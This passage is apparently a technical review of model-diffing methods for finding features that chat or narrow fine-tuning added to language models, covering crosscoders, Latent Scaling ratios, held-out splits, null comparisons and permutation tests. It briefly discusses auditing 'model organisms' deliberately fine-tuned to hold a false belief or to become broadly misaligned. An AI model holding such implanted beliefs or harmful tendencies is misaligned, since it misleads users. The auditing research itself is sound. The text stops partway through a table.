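Minder and colleagues applied the method to two crosscoders with 73,728 features each, one L1 and one BatchTopK, trained on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They fitted the scaling factors on 50 million tokens of web and chat text, which took about six hours per crosscoder on one H100 processor. They called a chat-only feature chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

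Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. For the reconstruction ratio, 18% of the chat-only features fell within the central 95% of the distribution for shared features, and 3.5% fell within the central 50%. A similar analysis found these artifacts in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, where the corresponding figures were 17.7% and 1.1% and the error ratios were even higher.

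In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 134 features had decoder lengths in the chat-only range, and most of them passed. Almost all their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of the shared features. To match the number of chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. At every cut-off they applied to both ratios, more of these features passed than of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features.

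The two crosscoders also differ in how well decoder lengths predict the ratios. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ has a correlation of 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio (presumably in absolute value, since a high $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ should go with a low ratio). Minder and colleagues conclude that the norm score is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this crosscoder. It is a poor proxy in the L1 crosscoder. A feature for questions about Gemma itself ranks 62nd among the chat-only features on the error ratio and 135th on the reconstruction ratio, but 2,686th on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, so someone who started with the most extreme norms would probably never reach it. Patching experiments also suggest that the ratios rank the L1 features better than the norm score does.

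The correlation of 0.87 is weaker support for the norm score than it looks, because a trained BatchTopK crosscoder nearly guarantees it. If training has minimised the squared error, no change to the base direction of feature $j$ can reduce the base error any further, which requires

$$\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\varepsilon^{\text{base}}(x_i)=0$$

where $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ is the base reconstruction error. The same holds for the chat model. Putting both conditions into the formula for $\beta$ gives

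$$\nu^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions. So the error ratio in such a crosscoder is the ratio of the decoder lengths again, reduced by the angle. A low value confirms that training converged and that the selection step didn't distort the lengths, but it adds little independent evidence about the base model. The L1 penalty breaks the condition above, so there the error ratio measures something that the decoder lengths have lost. The reconstruction ratio provides new information in both cases, because it depends on what the other features contribute.

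### Other models and narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 chat models and two models with more specialised fine-tuning. The specialised models are Meditron3, a version of Gemma's chat model fine-tuned on medical text, and a small Qwen reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many features had a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of at least 0.9, and how many of those Minder and colleagues counted as false because $\nu$ exceeded 0.6.

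| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific by norm | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific by norm | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

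The L1 crosscoder did badly everywhere, including on a different model family and a different kind of fine-tuning. BatchTopK had a noticeably higher error rate on Llama than on Gemma, although the rate for the 1B model rests on only 17 features. (For the 8B model, Minder and colleagues had the computing budget to fit the scaling factors on only 10 million tokens.)

On the two specialised models, BatchTopK made no false attributions because it assigned no features to the fine-tuned model by norm. Fine-tuning may have added no new directions, or it may have added some that the bias towards shared features hid, as Kassem and colleagues argue for narrow fine-tuning. Latent Scaling can't distinguish between these explanations because it only tests features that a dictionary has already learned.

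### Are features with low ratios easier to interpret?

If Latent Scaling removes artifacts, the features that pass should be easier to explain than those that fail. Minder and colleagues tested this by sorting 3,176 features from each crosscoder into bins by the sum of their ranks on the two ratios. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from thirty texts, ten from each third of the feature's activation range. They scored each explanation by how well it distinguished new texts that activated the feature from texts that did not. The two groups of texts were similar in meaning, which made the test harder than the usual comparison with random texts.

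Relatively few of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were interpretable, while Minder and colleagues describe those from BatchTopK as highly interpretable. They also found interpretable L1 features with low ratios, such as one for requests that exceed the model's knowledge ($\nu^{\varepsilon}=0.04$, $\nu^{r}=0.24$). But an L1 feature for complex ethical questions was interpretable too, even though its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 fails the cut-off. A concept shared by both models can have a clear meaning, so a good explanation of a feature doesn't show which model the concept belongs to.

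A feature with a low ratio may still be uninterpretable. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applied Latent Scaling to a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, using feature activations computed from the chat model. The features identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. The post suggests several possible reasons, including interference from the chat markers and a base dictionary that was too small.

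Chat markers also make the crosscoder result harder to interpret, since most features with low ratios are active mainly on these markers. In the L1 crosscoder, a feature for unclear user requests has 92% of its activations on them. The markers often disrupt the base model, so its activations on them may differ from the chat model's for reasons unrelated to the feature's concept.

### Correlated features and non-zero averages

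Minder and colleagues compare their ratios with the improvement in reconstruction from each fit and find a strong correlation, which follows from the algebra. The best-fitting $\beta$ reduces the squared error by $\beta^2\|d\|^2\sum f_i^2$, so the ratio of the base model's relative improvement to the chat model's is $\nu^2$ times a factor that depends on the overall sizes of the two targets. The correlation suggests that the code is correct, but it doesn't show whether the fit attributes the improvement to the right concept.

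The attribution can go wrong because the regression includes only one feature at a time. Suppose the base model lacks the tested concept, but both models contain a related one that is active on the same tokens at the same strength. If the two concepts' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the reconstruction fit gives 0.3 for the base model and 1.3 for the chat model, so $\nu^{r}=0.23$. If the related concept is three times as strong, the ratio rises to 0.47, just below the cut-off. The ratio can also be too low. If the base model contains a weak version of the tested concept, a related concept with a cosine similarity of −0.3 can exactly cancel it and produce a ratio of zero.

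Minder and colleagues handle this problem by using a lenient cut-off for the reconstruction ratio and comparing with shared features. The fifteen interpretable BatchTopK features they list have reconstruction ratios from 0.06 to 0.43, so even their best examples are often well above zero. They also remove features with a negative $\beta_{\text{base}}$, and attribute the negative values to complex interactions between features. In the L1 crosscoder, this removed 46 features when fitting the reconstruction and one when fitting the error. They report no removals for BatchTopK, but thirteen of the fifteen listed features have slightly negative error ratios, so they seem to have kept features with negative values in that crosscoder. The error ratio is less vulnerable to overlap because its target excludes the contributions of the other features. Fitting all the co-active features jointly would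 protect the reconstruction ratio as well.

A constant offset causes similar trouble. The regression has no intercept, so it attributes any constant part of an activation along $d$ to the feature. In the three-token example, adding 0.5 to every projection in both models changes $\beta_{\text{chat}}$ from 1 to 1.33 and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ from 0.2 to 0.53. The ratio doubles to 0.4, even though neither model's response to the concept has changed.

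Appendix E of the preprint doesn't mention centring the activations. A constant offset should have little effect on the error target, which excludes the decoder bias, because the bias should contain most of the offset. But the offset can affect the reconstruction target, which includes the bias, and the version in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, which fits the raw activations. Subtracting each model's average activation on tokens where the feature is inactive would remove the offset with little extra work.

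### Cut-offs without a natural value

The preprint uses 0.2 and 0.5 to identify chat-specific features on Gemma, and 0.6 to count false ones across models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses 0.3 and, for some comparisons, 0.6. None of these numbers follows from the definition of the ratio, and the counts depend heavily on them:

| Cut-off for $\nu$ | BatchTopK features below it | L1 features below it |
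|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 301 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 979 | 201 |
| 0.6 | 2,035 | 982 |

These figures are for Gemma's chat model. BatchTopK finds more features than L1 at each cut-off, so the comparison between crosscoders holds regardless of the cut-off. However, the number of concepts that chat-tuning added could be 300 or 2,000, depending on the cut-off. The share of L1 features judged false also depends on the criterion. Of the same 3,176 features, 67% count as false by the cut-off of 0.6, but only 18% have a reconstruction ratio within the central 95% for shared features.

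The shared features show what ratio to expect when a concept is present in both models. A cut-off for chat-specific features has to be based on how high the ratio can get through overlap and chance when a concept is absent, which the shared features don't show.

### A common space and rotated directions

Projecting a base activation on a chat direction makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates. This is a reasonable assumption for a base model and its chat version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little. The assumption fails for two models trained separately, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions. Jiralerspong and Bricken simulate this in their synthetic data by applying a random affine map to the second model's concepts. To compare Llama with Qwen, they learn a linear map between the models' activations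 and test whether a feature still has the same effect after it is mapped to the other model.

A concept's direction may differ even between a base model and its fine-tune. If the base model represents the concept at full strength on the same tokens, but along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the chat direction, the ratio is 0.3. If the directions are perpendicular, the ratio is zero, and the concept looks absent from the base model.

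BatchTopK seems to have many shared features whose two directions differ, a difference the norm score doesn't reveal. Minder and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of the shared features in their L1 crosscoder, but for only 61% in BatchTopK. The cut-off of 0.2 also admits 301 BatchTopK features, more than twice the 134 that are chat-only by norm. The additional features have base directions more than a fifth as long as their chat directions, so by the formula for a converged crosscoder, their error ratios can be below 0.2 only because the two directions differ. It would be wrong to call these features chat-specific, because a new direction doesn't imply a new concept.

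The most misleading case combines rotation with Latent Decoupling. Suppose a chat-only feature represents a concept in the chat model, and a base-only feature represents the same concept along a perpendicular direction in the base model. The chat-only feature then has a base norm of zero, and its error and reconstruction ratios are both near zero. It passes every cut-off, although the base model represents the same concept on the same tokens. A linear probe trained to predict the feature's activation from the entire base activation could detect the concept, because the probe can use any direction.

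## Held-out activations and matched inputs

Researchers estimate a Latent Scaling ratio from a sample of text. The estimate can be wrong if they used the same text to train the dictionary or choose the feature, and they can correct this by measuring the ratio again on new documents. It can also be wrong if the input format does not allow a fair comparison between the two models, and new documents in the same format will not correct that error.

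### Training, choosing and confirming

Training the dictionary, choosing the features that look model-specific, and confirming that choice each need separate documents, because training and choosing both fit chance patterns in the documents they use.

Training fits the decoder directions. In Gemma 2 2B a direction consists of 2,304 numbers, so if a feature is active on only a few hundred training tokens, its direction will partly represent the concept and partly whatever else those tokens had in common by chance. Suppose the concept part and the chance part of a chat direction are perpendicular and both have length 1, and the base model contains the concept at half strength. The ratio ν of the two models' fitted sizes should then be 0.5, but on the training tokens it isn't:

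| Tokens used for the fit | $\beta_{\text{chat}}$ | $\beta_{\text{base}}$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, chance part only in the chat model | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Training tokens, chance part in both models | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| New documents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

So reusing the training tokens can make a feature look more or less chat-specific than it is. The error due to chance shrinks as the feature becomes active on more tokens, so this is mainly a problem for rare features.

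Selecting features for their extreme measured ratios always biases those ratios toward the extreme. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 features, all with a true ratio of 0.6, and sampling text adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each measured ratio. About 100 features will then have a measured ratio below 0.3, and two or three of those will be below 0.2. A researcher who lists the 100 lowest will report an average ratio of about 0.27. On new documents, the same features will average about 0.6, and probably none will be below 0.3.

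True ratios differ between features, so the correction is usually smaller. If they vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to that of the measurement error, half of a feature's apparent distance from the average is error, and a feature measured at 0.3 will average 0.45 on new documents. The confirmation set can be used only once, because a researcher who looks at the result, changes the cut-off and measures again is now using it to select features.

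### Splitting by document

The split has to run between documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent. A token's activation depends on the words before it, so neighbouring tokens often have similar activations. Suppose a feature is active on 500 tokens, 100 in each of five conversations, and the errors of two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, those tokens contain as much information as

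$$\frac{500}{1+(100-1)\times 0.5}\approx 9.9$$

independent ones. The real uncertainty is about seven times as large as a calculation with 500 independent tokens would suggest.

A random split of the tokens would also put about 50 tokens from each of these five conversations in each half. Any peculiarity of the conversations would then appear in both halves and look like a confirmation. For the same reason, conversations that start from the same copied prompt belong in the same half.

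### What Minder and colleagues held out

Minder and colleagues computed ν on 50 million tokens from their crosscoders' training set, and used the same values to decide which features were chat-specific. Neither the individual values nor the number of features just below a cut-off has therefore been confirmed on held-out data. With so many tokens, the random error should be small for all but the rarest features, so most of the values would probably change little on new data. The comparison between the two kinds of crosscoder is even more reliable, because both were subject to the same errors and a gap of 2,132 false features against 1 is too large to come from this kind of noise.

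They separated the data more carefully elsewhere. For the pairs of chat-only and base-only features, they took the highest activations from the training set but counted the overlaps on validation data. Their causal tests used 512 separate chat interactions, with user requests from another public dataset and responses by Gemma's chat model. They had ranked the features on the training tokens, so if the ranking had been mostly due to chance, the top features would have done no better on the new conversations than the bottom ones. But the tests compare the two halves of a list of 3,176 features, so they can show that the ranking is informative but can't confirm any single feature.

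Minder and colleagues repeated these tests on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and got similar results with narrower confidence intervals. The repetition covered only the L1 crosscoder, which had trained on that data, so it wasn't another held-out test. But other models wrote the responses in the collection, so the repetition is evidence that the result doesn't depend on Gemma having written the text.

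### Fine-tuning data in dictionary training

Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations. They evaluate it on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. By default, the crosscoder's training text includes the organism's own fine-tuning data when it is available. The rest of the roughly 200 million tokens are web text, chat logs, and about 20 million tokens of prompts with responses generated by the base or the fine-tuned model.

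Including the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training data weakens the claim that the method would find an unknown behaviour, since an auditor who had the fine-tuning data could find the behaviour by reading it. It may also weaken the evidence from a feature's top-activating texts. For example, one model organism learned false baking advice from 40,000 synthetic documents. A crosscoder trained on such documents will probably have baking features, and their top examples will be about baking regardless of how fine-tuning changed the model.

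The choice of text is less likely to undermine a feature's assignment to one model, because both models are run on the same documents. Minder and colleagues included 39 million tokens of medical text in the training data for their medical comparison, and BatchTopK still assigned no features to the medical model. A loss that rewards representing differences might give a different result.

Kassem and colleagues repeated their analysis in two settings without the fine-tuning data. One was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model harmful more broadly, and the other was a false belief about a vote on abortion in Kansas. They report the same kinds of features as before, including ones for refusal and risky financial advice, and similar distributions of decoder lengths. They also conclude that the steering effects carry over, but their comparison of behaviour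 is largely qualitative, and one result fits badly with that conclusion. Subtracting the feature's direction suppressed the false claims about the vote when the fine-tuning data was included, but without that data the fine-tuned model made these claims "even under negative steering".

The check supports the claim that Delta-Crosscoder can find relevant directions without the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't establish that they are as good as those found with it. Eight organisms were also not tested. The training text still included the generated responses, which seems fair because an auditor with both models can generate them too.

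### Chat markers

The official chat markers often disrupt the base model, so *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used plain labels for both models. Kissane and colleagues decided against giving the official markers to the chat model alone. That would have kept each model in a familiar format, but the two would have received different tokens before the same text. Minder and colleagues kept the official markers for Gemma. For Llama, they substituted ordinary tokens, such as line breaks and hash signs, because the Llama models have very different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input) for some markers.

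Plain labels keep unfamiliar markers out of the base model's input, but they put the chat model's input in an unfamiliar format, and features that respond to the markers can't appear. Minder and colleagues count 265 chat-only features (1.6% of the dictionary) in the crosscoder with plain labels and 3,176 (4.3%) in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing markers and the smaller dictionary may partly explain the lower count.

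Patching experiments indicate that much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the markers, so ignoring them isn't a good solution. It would be better to compute ν on the same held-out conversations in both formats, and separately for markers and ordinary words. If a feature's ratio is low only on the markers, the base model's unfamiliarity with them may fully explain the low ratio.

### Scale and outliers

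Minder and colleagues also observed larger activations in the chat model. If every chat activation is 20% larger, a concept that takes up the same share of both models' activations gets a ratio of 0.83 instead of 1. A concept with a ratio of 0.23 drops to 0.19, just below the cut-off of 0.2. The chat model's errors also count 1.44 times as much in training, because squared errors grow with the square of the scale.

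Jiralerspong and Bricken correct for this by multiplying each model's activations by a constant, chosen so that their median length becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of dimensions in the two models' activations. One of their comparisons is between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 2,880 dimensions, and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, with 4,096. The target length for that pair is about 59. In a held-out test the constants should come from the training documents and stay fixed. They only correct a uniform difference, so if fine-tuning enlarged the activations mainly on certain kinds of tokens, an imbalance will remain.

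A few activations have norms large enough to dominate the training loss. Some of Qwen's had norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. The loss squares errors, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, and one such token in a hundred could have as much influence as all the others together. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude from the loss any activation whose norm is more than twice the batch median. Kissane and colleagues drop the beginning-of-sequence token for a similar reason.

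Masking protects the dictionary, but it could hide a real difference if fine-tuning greatly increased the norm of certain activations. A held-out test should drop a token for both models if it is masked for either, so that both fits cover the same tokens. The results should include the number of dropped tokens.

### Different tokenizers

A base model and its chat version normally split text into the same tokens, but two unrelated models may not. Where one has a single token for "1989", the other may have "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the activations by comparing the text that the tokens stand for:

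1. Skip tokens without content, such as whitespace and special markers.
2. Compare the next token of each model. If the text is the same, pair the two activations.
3. If it differs, extend the shorter piece of text by one token and compare again. Once the pieces match, pair the activations of their final tokens.
4. If no extension produces a match, keep the pairs found so far and discard the rest of the text.

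In the example, this pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". Out of 1,000 texts per pair of models, the procedure succeeded on 992 with Llama and Qwen and on 991 with GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. These counts are of whole texts, so they don't measure how many individual tokens have a suitable partner. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat texts, and many involved unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

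Matching two pieces of text doesn't guarantee that their activations are comparable. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the final token's activation captures the whole piece. A model that splits long numbers might need a feature for "second part of a number" that the other model doesn't need. That feature would be model-specific, but the difference would come from the tokenizer. Repeating the measurement on held-out text that both models split the same way would expose such cases. The procedure also skips special markers, so it can't find features that are active only on those markers.

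### A second kind of text

A held-out sample from the same source can show that a result doesn't depend on particular documents. It can't show whether the result depends on the kind of document. Suppose a feature has a ratio of 0.1 on chat logs and 0.8 on web pages, with the same fitted size in the chat model on both. If 95% of its squared activation falls on chat logs, the overall ratio is

$$0.95\times 0.1+0.05\times 0.8=0.135$$

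which is below the cut-off of 0.2. Every large held-out sample with the same mixture will confirm it. If the squared activation is divided equally, the ratio is 0.45 and the feature fails. Measuring the two kinds of text separately reveals that the base model already uses the direction on web pages, and that the difference is confined to chats.

Research on single-model sparse autoencoders gives some reason to expect this dependence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize* (2025) examines features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The features that did best on one set of questions varied greatly in how well they did on others. On one unfamiliar dataset, a few of them matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The dictionary for an earlier layer contained good features for several of the datasets, so part of the difficulty may be that features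 were chosen using a single kind of text.

Results for image models are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features gave better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than the models' original embeddings. Neither work compares two models, and a feature could keep its meaning on new text while its ratio changed. The ratio therefore needs to be measured separately on a second kind of text, with enough tokens on which the feature is active. The 512 conversations that Minder and colleagues used for their causal tests would have been suitable, since they came from a different dataset than the training text. However, the published ratios come only from the training set.

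## Null comparisons and permutation tests

A score can be stable across sets of documents and still be wrong, because an artifact of the training loss will reappear on any new set. A null comparison tests for such artifacts by applying the whole method to two models that don't differ in the relevant way. Any model-specific features it finds are false positives, and their number and strength give a baseline that a real result has to exceed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this kind for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

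### Two identical copies

Kassem and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have used a crosscoder to compare a model with itself. Their Delta-Crosscoder has an extra loss that rewards representing differences, so it might produce some where none exist. They trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The features not reserved for shared material had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so all of them looked shared.

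This is a weak null, because two identical copies produce identical activations when they read the same text. For any given feature activations $f(x_i)$, both decoders then have to solve the same problem:

$$\min_{D}\sum_i\|h_i-D\,f(x_i)\|^2$$

Training therefore moves both decoders towards the same solution. The extra loss has the same effect, since it penalises any predicted difference when the true difference is zero. The small spread around 0.5 probably comes from random starting values and incomplete training. The experiment is a useful check for bugs and unstable training, but there is no difference between the models for the crosscoder to misattribute. Complete Shrinkage, for example, requires a concept that is weaker in one model than in the other.

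The same test would be more informative for an L1 crosscoder. Latent Decoupling could appear even when the models are identical, because splitting a shared feature into two single-model features does not increase the L1 loss.

Dead features, which never activate, may also make the result look tidier than it is. Kassem and colleagues seem to start all decoder directions at the same length. A dead feature would keep that length in both models, so its score would stay at 0.5 however different the models were. In their two comparisons involving false facts, more than half of the features were dead. The range from 0.492 to 0.506 would be more convincing if it covered only active features.

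Scores from real fine-tunes are not far outside this range either. When Kassem and colleagues trained without the fine-tuning data, they reported the most extreme feature's score as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. At that score, one direction is about 11% longer than the other, compared with at most 3% in the null. Minder and colleagues would classify such a feature as shared. A single null run also doesn't show how much the null range varies between runs.

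Kassem and colleagues also report that no feature from their null comparison of two identical models passed their steering and inspection checks. It is unclear what passing would have meant, because identical models have no fine-tuned behaviour for a feature to reproduce.

Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and of 40% to 60% for older crosscoders. These figures are rates of missed detections, because they give the share of model organisms for which a method found no feature that passed the causal checks. A false positive would normally be a selected feature that turns out to be wrong. Kassem and colleagues select three features per organism and say that in most cases only the highest-ranked one had a systematic effect, so in those cases two thirds of the selected features failed the causal check.

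### Harder nulls

A stricter null comparison uses two models that differ measurably, but not in the way being studied. The designs below are based on standard experimental practice, and no crosscoder study appears to have used them.

One null comparison uses random changes to the weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) randomises a trained model by redrawing each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the original mean and variance. A researcher could do the same to the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's, then add the redrawn difference to the base model. The result differs from the base model by about as much as the chat model does, but without any fine-tuning. If a crosscoder finds 100 chat-only features in the real comparison and 80 in this one, most of the 100 are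 probably due to the size of the change. Random noise may still produce too few artifacts, since real fine-tuning changes weights in a coordinated way that could cause more.

A neutral fine-tune is a more realistic null. The base model can train on text it generated itself, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the real fine-tune. If the text is sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the gradient averages to zero at the starting weights, so the model drifts without being taught anything. General web text is less suitable because the model might learn something from it.

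Researchers can measure the effect of chance in fine-tuning by fine-tuning the base model twice on the same data with different random seeds and comparing the two resulting models. Both models should have learned the same behaviours, so a feature specific to one of them probably did not come from the data. If the random drift in the two runs is independent, the variance of the difference between them is twice the variance of one run's drift from the base model, which makes the test somewhat strict. A feature specific to one seed can still be a real difference between the two models, so this null comparison is evidence about the cause of a difference rather than whether it exists.

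*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random orthogonal transformations among the nulls that take little compute. To apply one here, a researcher could take two identical copies of a model and apply the same random rotation to all of one copy's activations. Both copies would still contain the same information, so a good crosscoder should find only shared features, with decoder vectors of equal length in both copies. But the Latent Scaling ratio ν should fall to about zero, so the researcher could use this null to measure how badly Latent Scaling fails when a concept changes direction.

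Each null comparison that requires training takes a lot of computing, so researchers will be tempted to run only a few. This limits what they can conclude. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a paper on an unrelated kind of model, compares two training methods with three runs each. It notes that an exact two-sided rank test then can't give a p-value below

$$\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}}=0.10$$

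even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The same limit would apply to three crosscoders trained on a real pair of models and three trained on null pairs. With four runs each the smallest possible value is 0.029, and with five it is 0.008.

### Swapping the models' activations

A permutation test needs no second fine-tune because it uses the real models and randomly shuffles the labels "base" and "chat". If the labels make no difference for a given feature, the result under the real labels should not be unusual compared with the results under shuffled labels. This version of the test is adapted from general statistics, and no crosscoder study found for this topic has run it.

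The test uses a finished dictionary, held-out documents, and β, the fitted size of a feature in one model's activations. For one feature with chat direction $d$, it works as follows:

1. For each token $i$, compute the feature's activation twice, once with the two models' activations in the correct encoder inputs and once with them exchanged. Call the average of the two $\bar f_i$.
2. For each document $g$, add up how much further the chat model's activations extend along $d$:
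$$\delta_g=\sum_{i\in g}\bar f_i\,\langle d,\ h_i^{\text{chat}}-h_i^{\text{base}}\rangle$$
3. Compute the observed difference:
$$D=\beta_{\text{chat}}-\beta_{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_g\delta_g}{\|d\|^2\sum_i\bar f_i^{\,2}}$$
4. Toss a coin for each document. On heads, exchange the two models' activations for the whole document, which only changes the sign of $\delta_g$. Recompute $D$.
5. Repeat this $B$ times. If $r$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(1+r)/(B+1)$.

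Suppose the feature is active in six documents, which contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and −0.05 to $D$. The total is 0.95. Of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six contributions, only the original and the one that makes the last contribution positive give a total of at least 0.95. The exact p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

The averaging in the first step is necessary because the encoder of a chat-only feature responds mostly to the chat model's activation. If the two models differ only by random noise, the feature will tend to be active where the noise pushes the chat activation along $d$. $D$ computed from the original activations will then be positive even though neither model contains more of the concept.

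Recomputing the activation after each swap causes the opposite problem. A truly chat-specific feature would be inactive on swapped documents, so these documents would drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. $D$ would then barely change, and the test could never detect the features it is meant to find. Averaging the activation over both orders avoids both errors because swapping does not change the average.

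### What exchangeability assumes

The p-value is valid only if the two models' activations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping them on any document would give equally probable data. In a medical trial, the experimenter ensures this by assigning treatments at random. Nobody assigned the base and chat models to documents at random, so here exchangeability is an assumption about what "no difference" means.

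The assumption also fails if all of the chat model's activations are 20% larger, as in an earlier example. Then $\delta_g$ will tend to be positive for every feature that represents anything in both models, and the test will reject the null for a reason unrelated to the concept. Rescaling the activations removes only a uniform difference, so a difference confined to chat markers calls for a separate test on ordinary words.

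The swap doesn't work for models with different architectures. If their activations have different numbers of dimensions, as in one of the pairs Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, neither model's activations fit the other's encoder input. Even if the numbers match, separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the swapped data would be meaningless. A learned linear map between the models would help only partly, because its errors would always be in the mapped model's activations, so the two sets of activations would still not be exchangeable.

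### Swapping before training

The test above keeps the dictionary fixed, so it can't show whether training tends to produce false model-specific features. To test that, a researcher swaps the two models' activations on a random half of the training documents, trains a new crosscoder on the mixture, and repeats every later step, including feature selection. This is a much harder test for the crosscoder than comparing two identical copies of a model, because the paired activations still differ as much as they do in the real comparison.

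However, counting the model-specific features in the retrained crosscoder would be misleading. Suppose the chat model has a concept that the base model lacks. After the swap, the concept appears in the first input on half of the documents and in the second input on the other half. The crosscoder can represent this accurately with two features, one for each input. Each feature will have zero norm for the other input, but neither is an artifact. So the null can contain many features exclusive to one input, in roughly equal numbers for each.

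A better statistic is the difference between the numbers of features specific to each model. In the replication by Kissane and colleagues, the crosscoder had about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific features, a difference of about 165. If the difference were smaller in each of 19 retrained crosscoders, the one-sided p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal counts, which would not be significant in this test. Their features could still be real, but the counts alone wouldn't distinguish the fine-tuned model from the base model.

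Retraining a crosscoder 19 times takes a lot of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train a single-model dictionary on 500 million tokens. At that rate, 19 runs would take more than nine days, and a crosscoder would probably take longer because it has to process two models' activations.

### Thousands of features at once

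A researcher who tests every feature in a dictionary will get many small p-values by chance. The largest dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained, for Llama 3 8B, have 131,072 features. If no feature in a dictionary of that size differed between two models, about 1,311 features would still have p-values below 0.01.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false result at 5%, each p-value has to be below

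$$\frac{0.05}{131{,}072}\approx 3.8\times10^{-7}$$

The smallest p-value that $B$ permutations can give is $1/(B+1)$, so this requires over 2.6 million permutations. That is feasible when each permutation only changes signs and adds, but not when each one requires training a crosscoder. The number of documents also limits the p-value. With $G$ documents there are $2^G$ ways to assign the signs, so a feature must be active in at least 22 held-out documents to be able to pass, and rarer features would fail however specific they were.

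One remedy is to test fewer features. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder has only 134 features that are chat-only by decoder norm. If only these are tested, each needs a p-value below 0.00037, which requires about 2,700 permutations and 12 documents per feature. The features have to be selected and tested on different documents.

The maximum-statistic method allows a test of the full dictionary with fewer permutations. In each permutation, the researcher swaps the same documents for all features, divides each feature's $D$ by its standard error so that noisy features don't dominate, and records only the largest ratio. A feature passes if its observed ratio exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, as Bonferroni does, and accounts for correlations between features.

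In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran a test of this kind on a single-model dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B. They compared 1,633 answers to introspective questions with 1,994 answers to practical ones, such as requests for recipes. In each of 200 permutations, they randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups and recorded the largest difference between the groups in any feature's average activation. They used the raw difference because reconstruction noise distorted the standardised one. They report p < 0.005, and the lowest possible value with 200 permutations is 1/201, or 0.00498.

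The result isn't surprising, since some features will distinguish answers about philosophy from answers about tomato soup. Up to 100 answers also came from the same prompt, so shuffling them individually, as if they were independent, can make a p-value too small.

Another approach is to accept some false results and limit their share, which is called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

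$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ features. With $q=0.05$, at most about 5% of the accepted features should be false positives on average, if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. The table compares the methods for 131,072 features.

| Method | Cut-off for p | Permutations needed | Expected protection |
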